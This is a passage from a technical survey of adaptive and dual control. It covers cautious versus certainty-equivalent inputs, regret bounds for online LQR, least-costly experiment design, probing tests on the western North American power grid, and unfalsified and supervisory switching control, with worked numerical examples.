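Certainty equivalence makes the first term zero with u = −y/b̂ = −2 and ignores the second. The *cautious* rule minimises the whole expression:

u = −b̂·y/(b̂² + P) = −0.4

Neither rule accounts for what happens after the next step. With two steps left, the last input should be cautious because no later input can use what it reveals, so the Bellman equation can be solved numerically. The table compares four choices of the first input, each followed by a cautious second one.

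| First input | Expected y² after one step | Variance of b left | Expected cost over two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (do nothing) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.60 |
| −0.4 (cautious) | 1.80 | 0.86 | 4.38 |
| −0.67 (best over two steps) | 1.89 | 0.69 | 4.29 |
| −2 (certainty-equivalent) | 5.00 | 0.20 | 6.97 |

The certainty-equivalent input yields the most information, though only incidentally, and performs much worse than doing nothing. The best first input is about 1.7 times the cautious one. It does slightly worse than the cautious input in the first step but more than makes up for this in the second. The overall improvement is only 2 percent here, but a longer horizon leaves more time to use the information.

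Planning also determines when to explore. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) compared approximate dual control with certainty equivalence and with a controller that receives a fixed bonus for exploring. In one task, accuracy mattered at the beginning and the end but not in between. The bonus controller explored the whole time, while the dual controller waited until the middle phase to explore aggressively.

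### When caution stops the learning

For a given P, the cautious input is largest when b̂ is one standard error from zero. As b̂ gets closer to zero, the cautious input shrinks, while the certainty-equivalent input grows without limit. With b̂ = 0.1, P = 1 and y = 1, the cautious input is −0.099 and reduces the variance by only 1 percent. If b̂ and y stayed the same, halving the variance would take about 50 steps. Engineers use the term *turn-off* for this cycle, in which uncertainty keeps the input small and the small input does little to reduce the uncertainty.

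Turn-off gets worse if b drifts, because the drift adds to P at each step. If the input is too small to offset this, P grows and the input shrinks further. With b̂ = 0.5, a rise in P from 1 to 4 cuts the cautious input from −0.4 to −0.12.

Whether the controller recovers depends on the plant. In this example, an uncontrolled output wanders, and after 100 steps it is typically about 10 units from its target. The cautious input is proportional to that deviation, so it eventually becomes large enough to be informative, and control resumes, but only after the output has strayed far from its target. In the heated room, the temperature varies by only about 1.15 degrees without control, so the input can remain too small to be informative. The heater can then stay almost off for a long time and appear merely ineffective.

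The cautious rule itself is old. Jia (2026), in *Sharp Critical Minimax Laws and No-Learning Thresholds in Continuous-Time Adaptive Control*, credits Åström and Helmersson with deriving it for a plant like this one, and shows that refusing to experiment can be the right decision. In the simplest of Jia's problems, the best action is −h, where h is an unknown gain between −H and H, and the controller learns about h only by acting. Over a period of length T, doing nothing gives the best possible worst case if and only if

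H⁴·T ≤ 1/2

The threshold for H is about 0.84 for T = 1 and about 0.27 for T = 100. A longer horizon therefore justifies experiments on weaker effects, but the threshold falls slowly as T grows. Just above the threshold, a controller that fails to experiment loses very little. For T = 1, the benefit of experimenting there grows roughly with the fourth power of √2·H² − 1.

Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026) study the optimal amount of probing over an unlimited horizon in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*. Earlier theory, partly from economics, required bounded inputs and costs. They allow unlimited inputs and quadratic costs, and prove that an optimal policy exists and that repeatedly applying the Bellman equation converges to that policy's cost. Each repetition multiplies the error by at most the discount factor (the weight of next period's cost relative to this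 period's).

In Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson's numerical example, the ideal input equals the unknown parameter, so acting on an estimate near zero produces a small, uninformative input. The optimal input is noticeably larger than the estimate when the estimate is small and its variance is large, and nearly equal to it elsewhere. However, their theory replaces the normally distributed prediction error for each measurement with a discrete variable of the same mean and variance, which takes only two values in the example. They leave open how much this changes the optimal policy.

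### A wrong model that the data never contradict

After turn-off, a large P at least indicates that the controller's estimates are uncertain. A certainty-equivalent controller can also settle permanently on a wrong model that fits all the data it collects, which theorists call *incomplete learning*.

In the heated room, a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, and the aim is to minimise the long-run average of y² + 0.25·u². The best gain is about 1.08. If the estimates are â = 0.69 and b̂ = 0.15, however, the best gain for the estimated model is 0.6. With this gain, the model predicts that deviations shrink by a factor of 0.69 − 0.15·0.6 = 0.6 per step, and the factor in the real room is also 0.9 − 0.5·0.6 = 0.6. The prediction errors therefore contain only noise, and nothing in them leads the controller to change its estimates or its gain. The long-run average stays about 15 percent above the minimum permanently.

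This is one point on a curve of self-confirming models. Data from earlier gains may rule some of them out, but once the gain stops changing, the data provide no new evidence. Bartos, Lee and colleagues note in *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) that a purely certainty-equivalent controller can get stuck this way, and its regret then grows in proportion to time.

The self-tuning regulator avoids this problem because it minimises only the variance of the output. If its estimates converge, they give the ideal gain even when they are wrong. This is no longer guaranteed when the objective also penalises the input.

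### The price of learning a constant plant

A controller can avoid incomplete learning by adding noise to its input, and a rough calculation shows how much it should add. Noise of variance v adds a cost proportional to v at each step, or v·T over T steps. By then, the estimates have an error variance of about 1/(v·T) in the direction that ordinary control leaves untested. The cost of using slightly wrong estimates is proportional to the squared error, so acting on them for another T steps adds about 1/v. Leaving out constants, the regret is

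v·T + 1/v

which is smallest at v = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. Running 100 times as long multiplies the total regret by 10, so the average extra cost per step falls to a tenth.

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, prove that no cleverer method improves on this rate. LQR stands for the *linear-quadratic regulator*, the optimal controller for a linear plant with a quadratic cost on state and input. They start from the plant's best gain and construct nearby plants that behave identically under it. In the heated room with gain g, these are the pairs (0.9 + g·Δ, 0.5 + Δ) for small Δ. Each has a slightly different best gain, so a controller that does well on all of them must tell them apart, and it can do so only by departing from g. For m inputs and n state variables, the regret is at least of order

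√(m²·n·T)

on some plant near any given one, apart from degenerate cases. Certainty equivalence with added random noise attains this rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the controller re-estimates the plant at intervals that keep doubling. That was surprising, because in many other learning problems undirected noise is a poor way to explore.

Directed exploration can still lower the cost in practice. The method of Bartos and colleagues reduces the penalty on states and inputs in directions where past data are sparse, then computes the best controller for the modified cost. It also attains the √T rate. In simulations of an aircraft and a drone over 200 steps, it needed less data to learn than exploration by added noise did.

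Regret can grow much more slowly if ordinary operation is informative. If the effect of the input is known, the controller can learn the rest without probing, because noise in the plant keeps moving the state. The error variance then falls as 1/t, and regret of order 1/t per step adds up to only about log T. *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently* (Cassel, Cohen and Koren, 2020) proves a bound of order log²T for this case. It proves the same bound when the plant's own dynamics are known but the effect of the input is not, provided the best controller uses every input direction. In the room example, if a is known, the controller can work out b from the observed persistence a − b·g unless the gain g is zero. When the best gain is close to zero, the input barely moves and √T regret is again unavoidable, even with one input and one state variable.

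Ziemann and Sandberg (2022), in *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems*, relate these cases through the information in the data. A policy that generates much more information than the optimal controller must incur substantial regret. If the optimal controller's data already determine everything that matters, there is little need to incur regret by experimenting. They extend the √T lower bound to some plants whose state the controller can't fully measure.

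### What the rates leave out

A regret rate describes growth over a long run and gives little information about the first hundred steps, when a controller knows least. In the one-step example, if b̂ had been 0.1 instead of 0.5, the certainty-equivalent input of −10 would have given an expected squared output of 101. The bound includes such a loss only in its constants, which can be very large. Ziemann and Sandberg show that plants that are hard to control are also hard to learn to control, and cite later work in which the effect on regret is exponential.

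Many bounds also assume away the most dangerous part of the problem, which is finding a controller that stabilises the system. Cassel and colleagues assume that the operator already has one, and Bartos and colleagues need an initial model good enough to design one. Cassel and colleagues point out that earlier bounds held only with high probability, and that the regret could be exponentially large in the remaining cases. Their own algorithm switches permanently to the known stabilising controller if the state or the gain exceeds a limit. This keeps the average regret under control but doesn't prevent the excursion that triggers the switch.

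A quadratic cost also does not jump at the point where a deviation becomes catastrophic. One deviation of 100 adds as much to the cost as 10,000 deviations of 1, although the large one may destroy the plant. Someone responsible for a power grid would not accept that trade, so a low expected regret would not reassure them.

### Randomising only when the data are insufficient

Designing for the worst case instead of the average changes when a controller should explore. Suppose a = 1.1 and b is either 0.5 or −0.5. At y = 1, an input of 1 leads to 1.6 or 0.6 before noise, so the worst-case square is 2.56. An input of −1 has the same worst case. If the controller chooses between 1 and −1 at random, the expected square is 1.46 for either value of b, and the output reveals the sign of b after either input. An input of 0 gives a square of 1.21 but reveals nothing about b, and the deviation keeps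 growing.

*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives an explicit controller of this kind for plants with several state variables and one input whose effect is unknown but within known bounds. When applying zero input isn't good enough, the possible values of this effect split into two mirror-image groups, one for each sign. The controller randomises as long as the worst case, given the data, is balanced between the groups. Once the data favour one group clearly enough, it becomes a deterministic certainty-equivalent controller. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) had already derived a similar rule for plants with as many inputs as state variables.

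In Rantzer's simulation, an unstable second-order plant starts near a direction in which deviations decay without control. The controller does nothing for three steps, because exploring there isn't worthwhile. It then randomises its input for a single step and quickly learns the parameters.

The guarantee holds for any disturbance sequence, but it is loose. In the simulated example, it allows the expected sum of squared states to reach 1,000 times the sum of squared disturbances. The theory also assumes that the plant's own dynamics are known, and it has yet to be extended to unknown dynamics and several inputs.

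### Exploring with a fallback

*A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) handles safety separately from learning. Its planner begins each cycle with a backup trajectory that stays within the limits for every parameter value still possible and every allowed disturbance. It then generates informative detours that rejoin the backup, and discards any that it can't prove safe. It scores the rest by how much they should shrink the range of possible parameters, with a preference for short ones. It chooses the highest-scoring detour whose predicted extra cost fits the remaining budget, or follows the backup if none fits.

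In the heated room example, suppose a = 0.9 is known, b lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the noise never exceeds 0.5 degrees, and the temperature must stay within 2 degrees of its target. A fixed gain of 1 is a safe backup, because from a deviation of 2 degrees it leaves a deviation of at most 0.7·2 + 0.5 = 1.9 degrees. When the room is at its target, a test input of up to 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9, is also safe. If the room is one degree too warm, the largest safe upward test input is 0.75. Once the controller learns from the data that b is at most 0.6, it can safely use stronger test inputs, up to 2.5 at the target.

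Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, add a version for cases where a guaranteed backup isn't available by construction, such as a racing car with uncertain tyre grip. It checks safety on sampled parameters and disturbances, so the safety guarantee is probabilistic. Both versions require a perfectly measured state, a known bound on disturbances, and constant parameters within a known range. If the plant's parameters drift out of that range, the planner may certify an unsafe experiment.

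## Designing the cheapest experiment on a system in live operation

Many operators prefer to disturb the plant once, for a limited time, and then install a better fixed controller, instead of using one that experiments for as long as it runs. For this experiment, they have to choose the strength, frequencies and duration of the test signal.

The classical approach is to limit the disturbance and find the signal that gives the most accurate model, or the best control, within that limit. In 2006, Bombois and colleagues instead fixed the performance that the next controller must reach and looked for the smallest disturbance that yields a model good enough to design that controller.

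Rojas, Agüero and colleagues proved in *On the Equivalence of Least Costly and Traditional Experiment Design for Control* that, for several versions of the problem, both approaches lead to the same signal, up to scale. In the simplest open-loop case, doubling a signal's power doubles both the disturbance and the information, so the best mix of frequencies is the same whichever of the two is fixed. The approaches still differ in practice, because an operator who uses up a fixed disturbance budget may disturb the system to gain accuracy that the next controller doesn't need.

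### From the test signal to the new controller

In the earlier heated-room example, a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, and the present gain of 1 leaves the output variance 19 percent above the minimum. The new controller has to come within 1 percent of the minimum. For N steps, the operator adds a random test signal r with variance v to the input.

The calculation starts from the information matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix P of the estimation errors. It is a sum:

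P⁻¹ = N·(M_r + M_e)

M_r comes from the test signal and is proportional to its power. M_e comes from the natural noise, which moves the plant even without a test signal. In the room, each step of noise adds about 1.2 units of information about a − b and none about b, because under a fixed gain the response to noise depends only on a − b. The test signal adds 1.2v units about a − b and 4v about b.

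The matrix determines an *uncertainty region*, an ellipse around the estimates θ̂ that contains the true parameters θ with a chosen probability:

(θ − θ̂)ᵀP⁻¹(θ − θ̂) < χ

For two parameters and a probability of 95 percent, χ is about 6.

The new controller will work on some plants other than the estimated one. For the room, the controller's gain is â/b̂, and it meets the 1 percent target on every plant for which a − b·(â/b̂) lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If the estimates are correct, these plants form a narrow strip around the line a = 1.8b. The experiment is good enough if the whole ellipse fits inside the strip.

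Bombois and colleagues define the cost as

J = α_y·(variance that r adds to the output) + α_u·(variance that r adds to the input)

with weights chosen by the operator. In the room, with only the output counted, a test signal of variance v raises the output variance by 100·v percent.

Performance is also lost during the experiment because the old controller stays in place. *Experiment Design for Batch-To-Batch Model-Based Learning Control* (Forgione, Bombois and Van den Hof, 2013) adds this loss to the performance loss caused by the excitation. For the room, the loss from keeping the old controller is 16 percent of the present output variance per step. The table gives totals as multiples of one step's present output variance.

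| Steps | Rise in output variance | Total added disturbance | Total with the old controller's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 55% | 274 | 354 |
| 800 | 24% | 194 | 322 |
| 2,000 | 6% | 126 | 446 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 101 | 1,701 |

A longer experiment can use a much weaker signal, but the total disturbance never falls below about 96, because the noise provides no information about b. When the time spent waiting is also counted, the best length is about 800 steps. The new controller then reduces the variance at each step by at least 15 percent, which makes up for the added disturbance in about 1,300 steps.

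### Learning from normal operation

Noise can sometimes provide all the information. If the present controller is complex enough to meet the order condition given earlier, M_e is invertible, and a long enough record of normal operation will shrink the ellipse as far as necessary. Noise still helps when it isn't sufficient. *Least Disturbing Closed-Loop Identification Experiment for Control* (Bombois, Scorletti and Van den Hof, 2005) shows that for some common model structures this is why a closed-loop experiment needs a weaker added signal than an open-loop one.

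The plant in the simulation mentioned earlier, in which 4,901 samples of normal operation were enough, had six unknown parameters, and the new controller had to suppress slow disturbances better. To check the figure, Bombois and colleagues collected that many samples, designed the controller and tested it against the whole uncertainty region. The worst plant in the region only just met the requirement at low frequencies, so the experiment was about the right length.

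For records of 500 to 4,500 samples, optimising the mix of frequencies in an added test signal reduced the cost by a factor of two to three compared with white noise that met the same requirement. White noise has equal power at all frequencies, and some of that power disturbs the plant but provides little information that the new controller needs.

Collecting data from normal operation keeps losses low only if the present controller is tolerable. If the room's controller also reacts to the previous output, through the term −0.2·y(t−1) used earlier, it meets the order condition. But reaching the 1 percent target without a test signal would then take about 8,400 steps. The old controller's shortfall over that time comes to about 1,150 units, more than three times the total loss from the 800-step experiment.

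### When the assumptions fail

Bombois and colleagues assume that the true plant is one of the models being considered, so that noise is the only source of error. If the plant is not among them, more data will shrink the confidence ellipse around the wrong parameter values.

Identification without a test signal is especially vulnerable to this, because it infers b from small details of the loop's behaviour. Suppose the room's next temperature also depends slightly on the previous one, through a term 0.05·y(t−1) that the model leaves out. After 8,400 steps without a test signal, the estimates would be near â = 0.65 and b̂ = 0.25, yet the formula would give a typical error in b̂ of only 0.05. With the resulting gain of 2.6, the output variance would be 22 percent above the noise variance, compared with 17 percent under the old controller. A random test signal r largely avoids this error, because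 nothing else in the room varies with r. The estimate b̂ would still average 0.5, and the new gain would be about 1.84.

The plant also has to stay the same while the data are collected. Collecting 4,901 samples takes less than 90 minutes at one per second, but more than 13 years at one per day. If the plant changes in that time, the operator has to keep tracking the changes.

### Needing a model to design the experiment

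M_r, M_e, the cost and the set of tolerated plants all depend on the plant the experiment is meant to identify. Bombois and colleagues call this circularity "inherent for all experiment design problems" and start from a preliminary estimate. In their simulation, they obtained it from 500 open-loop samples with white noise of variance 1 as the input. The 4,901 undisturbed samples therefore depended on an earlier experiment that disturbed the plant.

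A robust design allows for errors in the preliminary estimate. Bombois and colleagues drew 46 plausible plants at random from the range of uncertainty around that estimate and computed the necessary record length for each. The lengths had a standard deviation of 383 samples, and the longest was the 5,897 given earlier, about 20 percent more than the original answer. They state 80 percent accuracy and confidence for this procedure, but by their formula, 46 draws are enough for 94 percent confidence that the longest record suffices for 94 percent of plausible plants. When the length is fixed and the designer chooses the signal, the same signal must work for every plant drawn.

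Another option is to redesign the experiment as data come in. Ito and Proutiere's method, described earlier, does this once, after a rough initial estimate. Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025) redesign the experiment at every step in *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems*. They leave the existing controller in place and add the probing input that should reduce the estimation errors most while keeping the change in the output within set limits. If no probing input would keep the change within those limits, they add none until the effects of earlier probing fade.

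In the room at a gain of 1, a probe changes the next temperature by half the probe's size, and 40 percent of any earlier change remains. With a limit of 0.5 degrees, the operator could add up to 1 unit in either direction if no earlier probing had affected the temperature. If earlier probing had already warmed the room by 0.5 degrees, the permitted range would be −1.4 to 0.6 units. These ranges depend on the current estimates, which may be wrong. If b̂ were 0.25, half the true value, a probe of 2 units would seem safe but would shift the temperature by 1 degree.

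Before each batch, Forgione and colleagues re-estimate the plant, update the controller and choose the test signals for all remaining batches. This lets them weigh the disturbance the signals cause now against the better control they allow later. They also cap the total cost of each batch.

Most of this theory concerns linear models with a few parameters. Neural networks usually need far more data, so the choice of input matters more, but *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), a review of classical and learning-based methods, reports that input design for neural networks has received little attention. It is still an open question how to choose inputs while also ensuring that the learned model has the properties control requires.

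### Probing the western North American grid

Nobody can take the Western Interconnection, the grid that links western Canada with the western United States, out of service for an experiment. Distant groups of generators can swing against each other through its long transmission lines, at frequencies between about 0.2 and 0.9 cycles per second. Each swing is a mode with its own damping, which determines how quickly it dies out. According to *Thirty Years after 1996* (Trudnowski, 2026), a north–south oscillation on 10 August 1996 grew until the grid split into four islands and 31 gigawatts of load lost power. Simulations at first failed to reproduce the event, so engineers had to correct their models.

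Normal operation constantly provides data on these modes, because customers switch loads on and off at random. But *WECC Dynamic Probing Tests* (Trudnowski, Pierre and colleagues, 2008) reported that estimates from such data were often not accurate enough, and that probing made them much more accurate. The tests injected a signal through the Pacific DC Intertie, a direct-current line between the Pacific Northwest and Southern California. Operators can adjust the power flow on this line quickly and precisely.

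The engineers concentrated the signal on the frequencies of the grid's modes, much as least-costly design recommends. *Probing Signal Design for Power System Identification* (Pierre, Zhou and colleagues, 2010) describes a sum of sinusoids in that range, with a period of more than two minutes, which operators repeated up to 15 times. The grid's response to the signal repeats with each period but the noise does not, so averaging 15 periods reduces the noise power by a factor of 15.

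*Use of the WECC WAMS in Wide Area Probing Tests*, which covers three major tests in 2005 and 2006, reports that a probing signal of ±20 megawatts roughly doubled the grid's apparent natural noise but interfered very little with operations. The main alternative, connecting a 1,400-megawatt braking resistor at Chief Joseph in Washington State for half a second, was much more abrupt.

Bonneville Power Administration's *PDCI Probing and Chief Joseph Brake Test Plan* (2025) follows annual tests since 1999. It schedules one day of tests in June, when hydroelectric output is high, and one in September, when thermal plants dominate. The main signal of ±20 megawatts lasts 20 minutes, in 12 periods of 100 seconds. The line must be carrying more than 1,000 megawatts, so the signal changes its flow by less than 2 percent. Before sending the main signal, operators check the equipment with steady steps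 of 20 megawatts, one period of the main signal, and single sinusoids at four frequencies.

Most of the safeguards are conditions for starting the test. The grid must be within its normal limits and free of detected oscillations. The estimated damping of the relevant north–south mode must be above 9 percent when Alberta is connected to the rest of the grid, or 5 percent for a different mode when it isn't. Operators therefore use a rough estimate from normal operation to judge whether it is safe to run the test that gives a better one. The Bonneville Power Administration notifies the other grid operators the day before, and the person who injects the signal first checks with the dispatcher and the test director. The test ends immediately if a disturbance occurs during probing, and it can be suspended if the operators' workload peaks.

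Probing also helped engineers design a new controller. In the 1970s, engineers had tried to damp the oscillations by adjusting the line's power flow in response to a local measurement, but this destabilised another mode while damping the intended one. Engineers on a later project used synchronised measurements from distant places instead, and probed the grid with the new controller disconnected before they let it act. *PDCI Damping Controller Test Results and Project Summary* (Schoenwald, Pierre and colleagues, 2019) reports nearly 100 such tests since 2009. All indicated that the controller would add damping to oscillations between 0.1 and 1 cycle per second.

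Schoenwald and colleagues used these measurements to calculate how far they could raise the gain. They expected instability at about 28 megawatts per millihertz of frequency difference, set 14 as the highest prudent value and recommended 9 to 12. When they connected the controller, the measured response closely matched the calculated one. The controller ran unattended for a month in 2018, but Trudnowski reports that it isn't operating now. By his account, damping problems began to subside around 2015, as solar power in Southern California changed the flows on the main north–south lines.

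Three decades of tests and measurements have also corrected engineers' understanding of the grid. In 1996 they knew of two north–south modes, mostly suspected the wrong one of being more widespread and troublesome, and did not know that an east–west mode existed. The Western Interconnection Modes Review Group's *Modes of Inter-Area Power Oscillations in the Western Interconnection* (2021) adds that when Alberta disconnects, one north–south mode disappears and the other becomes slower and less damped, so one set of estimates can't serve for both conditions.

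Probing from a single line can also miss modes. Simulations had suggested two modes centred on British Columbia, but Follum and Trudnowski (2025), in *Validating Model-Based Analysis of the British Columbia Modes using Measurements*, found only one of them during four probing tests between 2022 and 2024. They could estimate the second mode in only two of eight larger disturbances, both caused by the braking resistor. Their best hypothesis is that the mode exists but is hard to excite and so well damped that it doesn't threaten the grid's reliability.

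## Choosing among candidate controllers: unfalsified control and supervisory switching

An operator who already has a few controllers may only need to know which of them suits the plant. Recorded data can rule out some of them without anyone having to connect them or identify the plant. *The unfalsified control concept and learning* (Safonov and Tsao, 1997) turned this idea into a theory. Data *falsify* a controller if they show that it would have missed its performance target. The remaining controllers are *unfalsified*, and this set shrinks as data come in.

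### Testing a controller without connecting it

Suppose a candidate controller computes u(t) = g·[r(t) − y(t)], where r is the target. Given a record of inputs and outputs, one can solve for the target that would have made this candidate apply the recorded inputs:

r̃(t) = y(t) + u(t)/g

This is the *fictitious reference signal*. The plant responds to its inputs in the same way whichever controller computes them, so if the target had been r̃, the candidate would have produced exactly the recorded data. The record is therefore a real experiment on the candidate, although nobody chose r̃ as the target.

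A common cost for judging the result is

V = [Σu² + Σ(r̃ − y)²] / [Σr̃² + α]

where α is a small positive constant. The sums run from the start of the record, and V keeps the highest value reached so far. A high cost means that the candidate would have needed large inputs, or left large errors, in response to a modest target.

An example is the unstable plant from the discussion of robust control, y(t+1) = 1.1·y(t) + b·u(t), where b is 0.5 or −0.5 and no fixed gain works for both. The candidate controllers have gains of 2 and −2. The true b is 0.5, so only the gain of 2 stabilises the plant. The target is 1, the output starts at 0, there is no noise, and the operator happens to connect the controller with a gain of −2.

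| Step | Output | Input | Fictitious reference for −2 | Fictitious reference for 2 | Cost of −2 | Cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −3 | 12.5 | 5 |

For the connected gain, −2, the fictitious reference is the real target. The two gains have equal costs after one step. After the next, −2 has produced growing inputs for a target of 1, while a gain of 2 could reasonably have produced the same inputs for targets of −1 and −3. If the operator tolerates a cost of up to 12, the data have now falsified −2, and the operator replaces it with 2. The output is −3.1 at the next step, then 0.69, and it settles at 1.11 because a purely proportional controller leaves some error. The recovery raises the cost of 2 to 9.9, which is below the limit, so it stays connected.

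Later versions rank the controllers by loss instead of discarding them permanently. They switch to the candidate with the lowest loss whenever the connected controller's loss exceeds that minimum by a margin ε.

### A bank of models under a supervisor

*Supervisory switching* selects a controller by testing models. Morse (1996), in *Supervisory control of families of linear set-point controllers Part I. Exact matching*, described a simple high-level controller, the *supervisor*, that switches between other controllers to bring the output to a constant target. Each model in a bank has a controller designed for it. The models all predict the output in parallel, a monitor adds up each model's squared prediction errors, and the supervisor connects the controller whose model has the smallest total. The method applies certainty equivalence to a list of models instead of a continuous estimate.

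If two models predict about equally well, noise could make the supervisor switch back and forth endlessly, and switching between two stabilising controllers can itself destabilise a plant. One safeguard is a *dwell time*, a minimum period between switches. But a bad controller can do a lot of damage before the period ends, as Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, point out, and on a nonlinear plant the signals may even become infinite in that time. They prefer *hysteresis*, under which the supervisor switches only when the connected controller's monitor exceeds the smallest one by a factor of 1 + h. With m candidates, the number of switches is then at most

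1 + m + m·ln(G)/ln(1 + h)

where G is the factor by which the smallest monitor has grown. For five candidates and G = 100, the limit is 247 switches if h = 0.1 and 62 if h = 0.5.

Hespanha and colleagues prove that all signals stay bounded under any bounded noise and disturbances, and that the output converges to its target without noise or disturbances. They assume that the plant is linear, its parameters lie in a known, bounded range, unmodelled dynamics are small enough, and at least one candidate controller works robustly for each plant in the range.

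### Covering a range with a few controllers

The last assumption requires a finite list of controllers for infinitely many possible plants. *Multiple Model Adaptive Control, Part 1* (Anderson, Brinsmead and colleagues, 2000) shows that such a list exists under mild conditions, and how to find one. A controller that works on one plant also works on plants close to it, so finitely many controllers can cover a bounded range of plants.

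In the heated room, suppose a = 0.9 is known, b lies between 0.2 and 2, and every deviation must shrink by at least half per step. A gain g achieves this if b·g lies between 0.4 and 1.4. A gain of 2 covers values of b from 0.2 to 0.7, and a gain of 0.57 covers the rest. Covering the whole range takes six gains if deviations must shrink by at least 80 percent per step, and 21 if they must shrink by at least 95 percent.

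The list grows much faster with the number of unknown parameters. If five parameters were each divided into six intervals, there would be 7,776 combinations. Fu (2014), in *Switching Adaptive Control*, names the large number of candidates as a problem for future work. Trying them one at a time would be impractical, but data can eliminate many without a trial. Suppose the noise in the room never exceeds 0.5 degrees, and an input of 2 raises the temperature from its target to 1 degree above it. Then b must lie between 0.25 and 0.75, which rules out three of the six regions in the 80 percent design.

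### Locking on to the wrong controller

If no model in the bank is close to the plant, the model that predicts best may be paired with the worst controller. In *Stability of Unfalsified Adaptive Control Using Multiple Controllers*, Wang and Safonov report simulations in which an established multiple-model scheme discarded a stabilising controller and locked on to a destabilising one.

Two models are enough to reproduce this in the heated room, where a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. Model A has a = 1 and b = 1, which gives a gain of 1. Model B has a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, which gives a gain of 5. The supervisor starts with the gain of 1, which leaves 40 percent of each deviation after one step. Model A predicts that nothing will remain, while model B correctly predicts 40 percent. A's accumulated squared error settles 19 percent above B's, so a supervisor with h = 0.1 switches to the gain of 5.

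Each step now reverses the sign of the temperature deviation and makes it 1.6 times as large. Model B predicts a factor of 0 and model A predicts a factor of −4. Model B's prediction is closer to the actual factor of −1.6, so the supervisor keeps the gain of 5 and the temperature swings keep growing, even though the gain of 1 would stop them.

The unfalsified cost ranks the two gains correctly. With a target of zero and the data recorded at the gain of 5, the fictitious reference for the gain of 1 is −4·y. This grows as fast as the temperature, so the cost of the gain of 1 stays at about 3.1. The fictitious reference for the gain of 5 is the real target, which stays at zero, so the cost of that gain grows without limit.

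In *Cost-detectability and Stability of Adaptive Control Systems*, Wang, Paul and colleagues call a cost and a set of candidate controllers *cost-detectable* if, on any plant, the final controller's cost stays bounded exactly when the data show no instability. They prove that costs like V have this property if a stable calculation can recover each candidate's reference from past inputs and outputs. For fixed linear controllers, this condition is also necessary.

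Some ordinary controllers violate this restriction. One example is u(t) = e(t) − 2·e(t−1), where e = r − y is the tracking error. To recover e from the record, we compute e(t) = u(t) + 2·e(t−1), which doubles any earlier mistake at every step. An initial mistake of 0.001 exceeds 1,000 after 20 steps. The computed reference then dominates both the numerator and the denominator of V, and the cost approaches 1 whatever the plant is doing. Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon (2007), in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, remove the restriction by splitting each controller into two stable parts and computing a filtered version of the reference, which avoids the unstable step.

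### How much "no plant model" assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that if the cost function is cost-detectable, the set of candidates is finite and at least one candidate stabilises the plant, then only finitely many switches occur and the resulting system is stable. They assume nothing else about the plant, which may be nonlinear, unstable or of infinite order. Bengt Mårtensson had shown in 1985 that a search through possible controllers could succeed on similarly weak assumptions, but Fu calls his method impractical because it tries controllers exhaustively and overshoots badly during the search.

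The switching rule needs no plant model, as claimed, but the designer needs some knowledge of the plant to choose the candidates. The gains of 2 and −2 in the example suit a plant whose b has a magnitude of about 0.5. If b were 5, both gains would destabilise the plant, and no switching rule could help. Dehghani and colleagues likewise note that it makes sense to assume that one of the candidates is stabilising only if the designer knows something about the plant.

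Noise is also a problem. The switching algorithm in these papers sets noise, disturbances and the initial state to zero for simplicity. In a noisy room with a constant target of zero, the cost of a good controller connected from the start would rise indefinitely, because the numerator of V keeps growing while the denominator stays at α.

More seriously, the theorem describes only how the process ends. Dehghani and colleagues considered the plant dy/dt = y + u, which needs a gain above 1 for stability, with candidate gains of 2 and 0.5. They started with the gain of 2 and a target of sin t, and allowed a switch every five seconds. The algorithm switched to the destabilising gain of 0.5 at the first opportunity.

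The formula for V explains why. While the gain of 2 is connected, its own cost is about 5. To produce the same inputs, the gain of 0.5 would have needed a target about three times as large as the real one. The formula divides by the square of the target, so the cost for the gain of 0.5 is below 3. The algorithm therefore ranks the gain of 0.5 higher, based on data recorded when that gain was not connected and did not have to stabilise anything. Dehghani and colleagues prove that this can continue indefinitely. As long as a stabilising controller keeps the signals bounded, the cost of a destabilising candidate need not grow, so the instability may not show until that candidate is connected.

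How long it then stays connected depends on where the plant starts.

| Initial state | Time with the destabilising gain connected | Largest input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 seconds | 4 |
| 10 | 20 seconds | 7,483 |
| 120 | 35 seconds | 1.2 million |

The initial deviation counts against the gain that has to remove it, and because V never falls, that gain keeps its bad score long after the deviation has gone. The algorithm won't switch away from the other gain until that gain's score is even worse. A shorter dwell time doesn't solve the problem either. With a dwell time of one second and an initial state of zero, the algorithm connected the destabilising gain twice, for seven seconds in total.

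No fixed bound on the damage holds for all initial states, which I consider a severe limitation for any plant that can break.

 Dehghani and colleagues concede, however, that perhaps no algorithm could avoid this if it really assumes nothing about the plant.

### Repairs

In *Improving the Transient Performance of Unfalsified Adaptive Control with Modified Hysteresis Algorithms*, Jin, Siahaan and colleagues attribute poor transient performance to a switching margin ε that is too small. A small ε keeps the connected controller's cost close to the lowest available, but it also causes more switches, and each switch to a destabilising controller lets the signals grow again.

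In a simulation of the same plant, starting with the destabilising gain, the output and input reached the thousands with ε = 0.1. Raising ε to 1 or replacing the fixed margin with a 20 percent one reduced the peaks to the tens.

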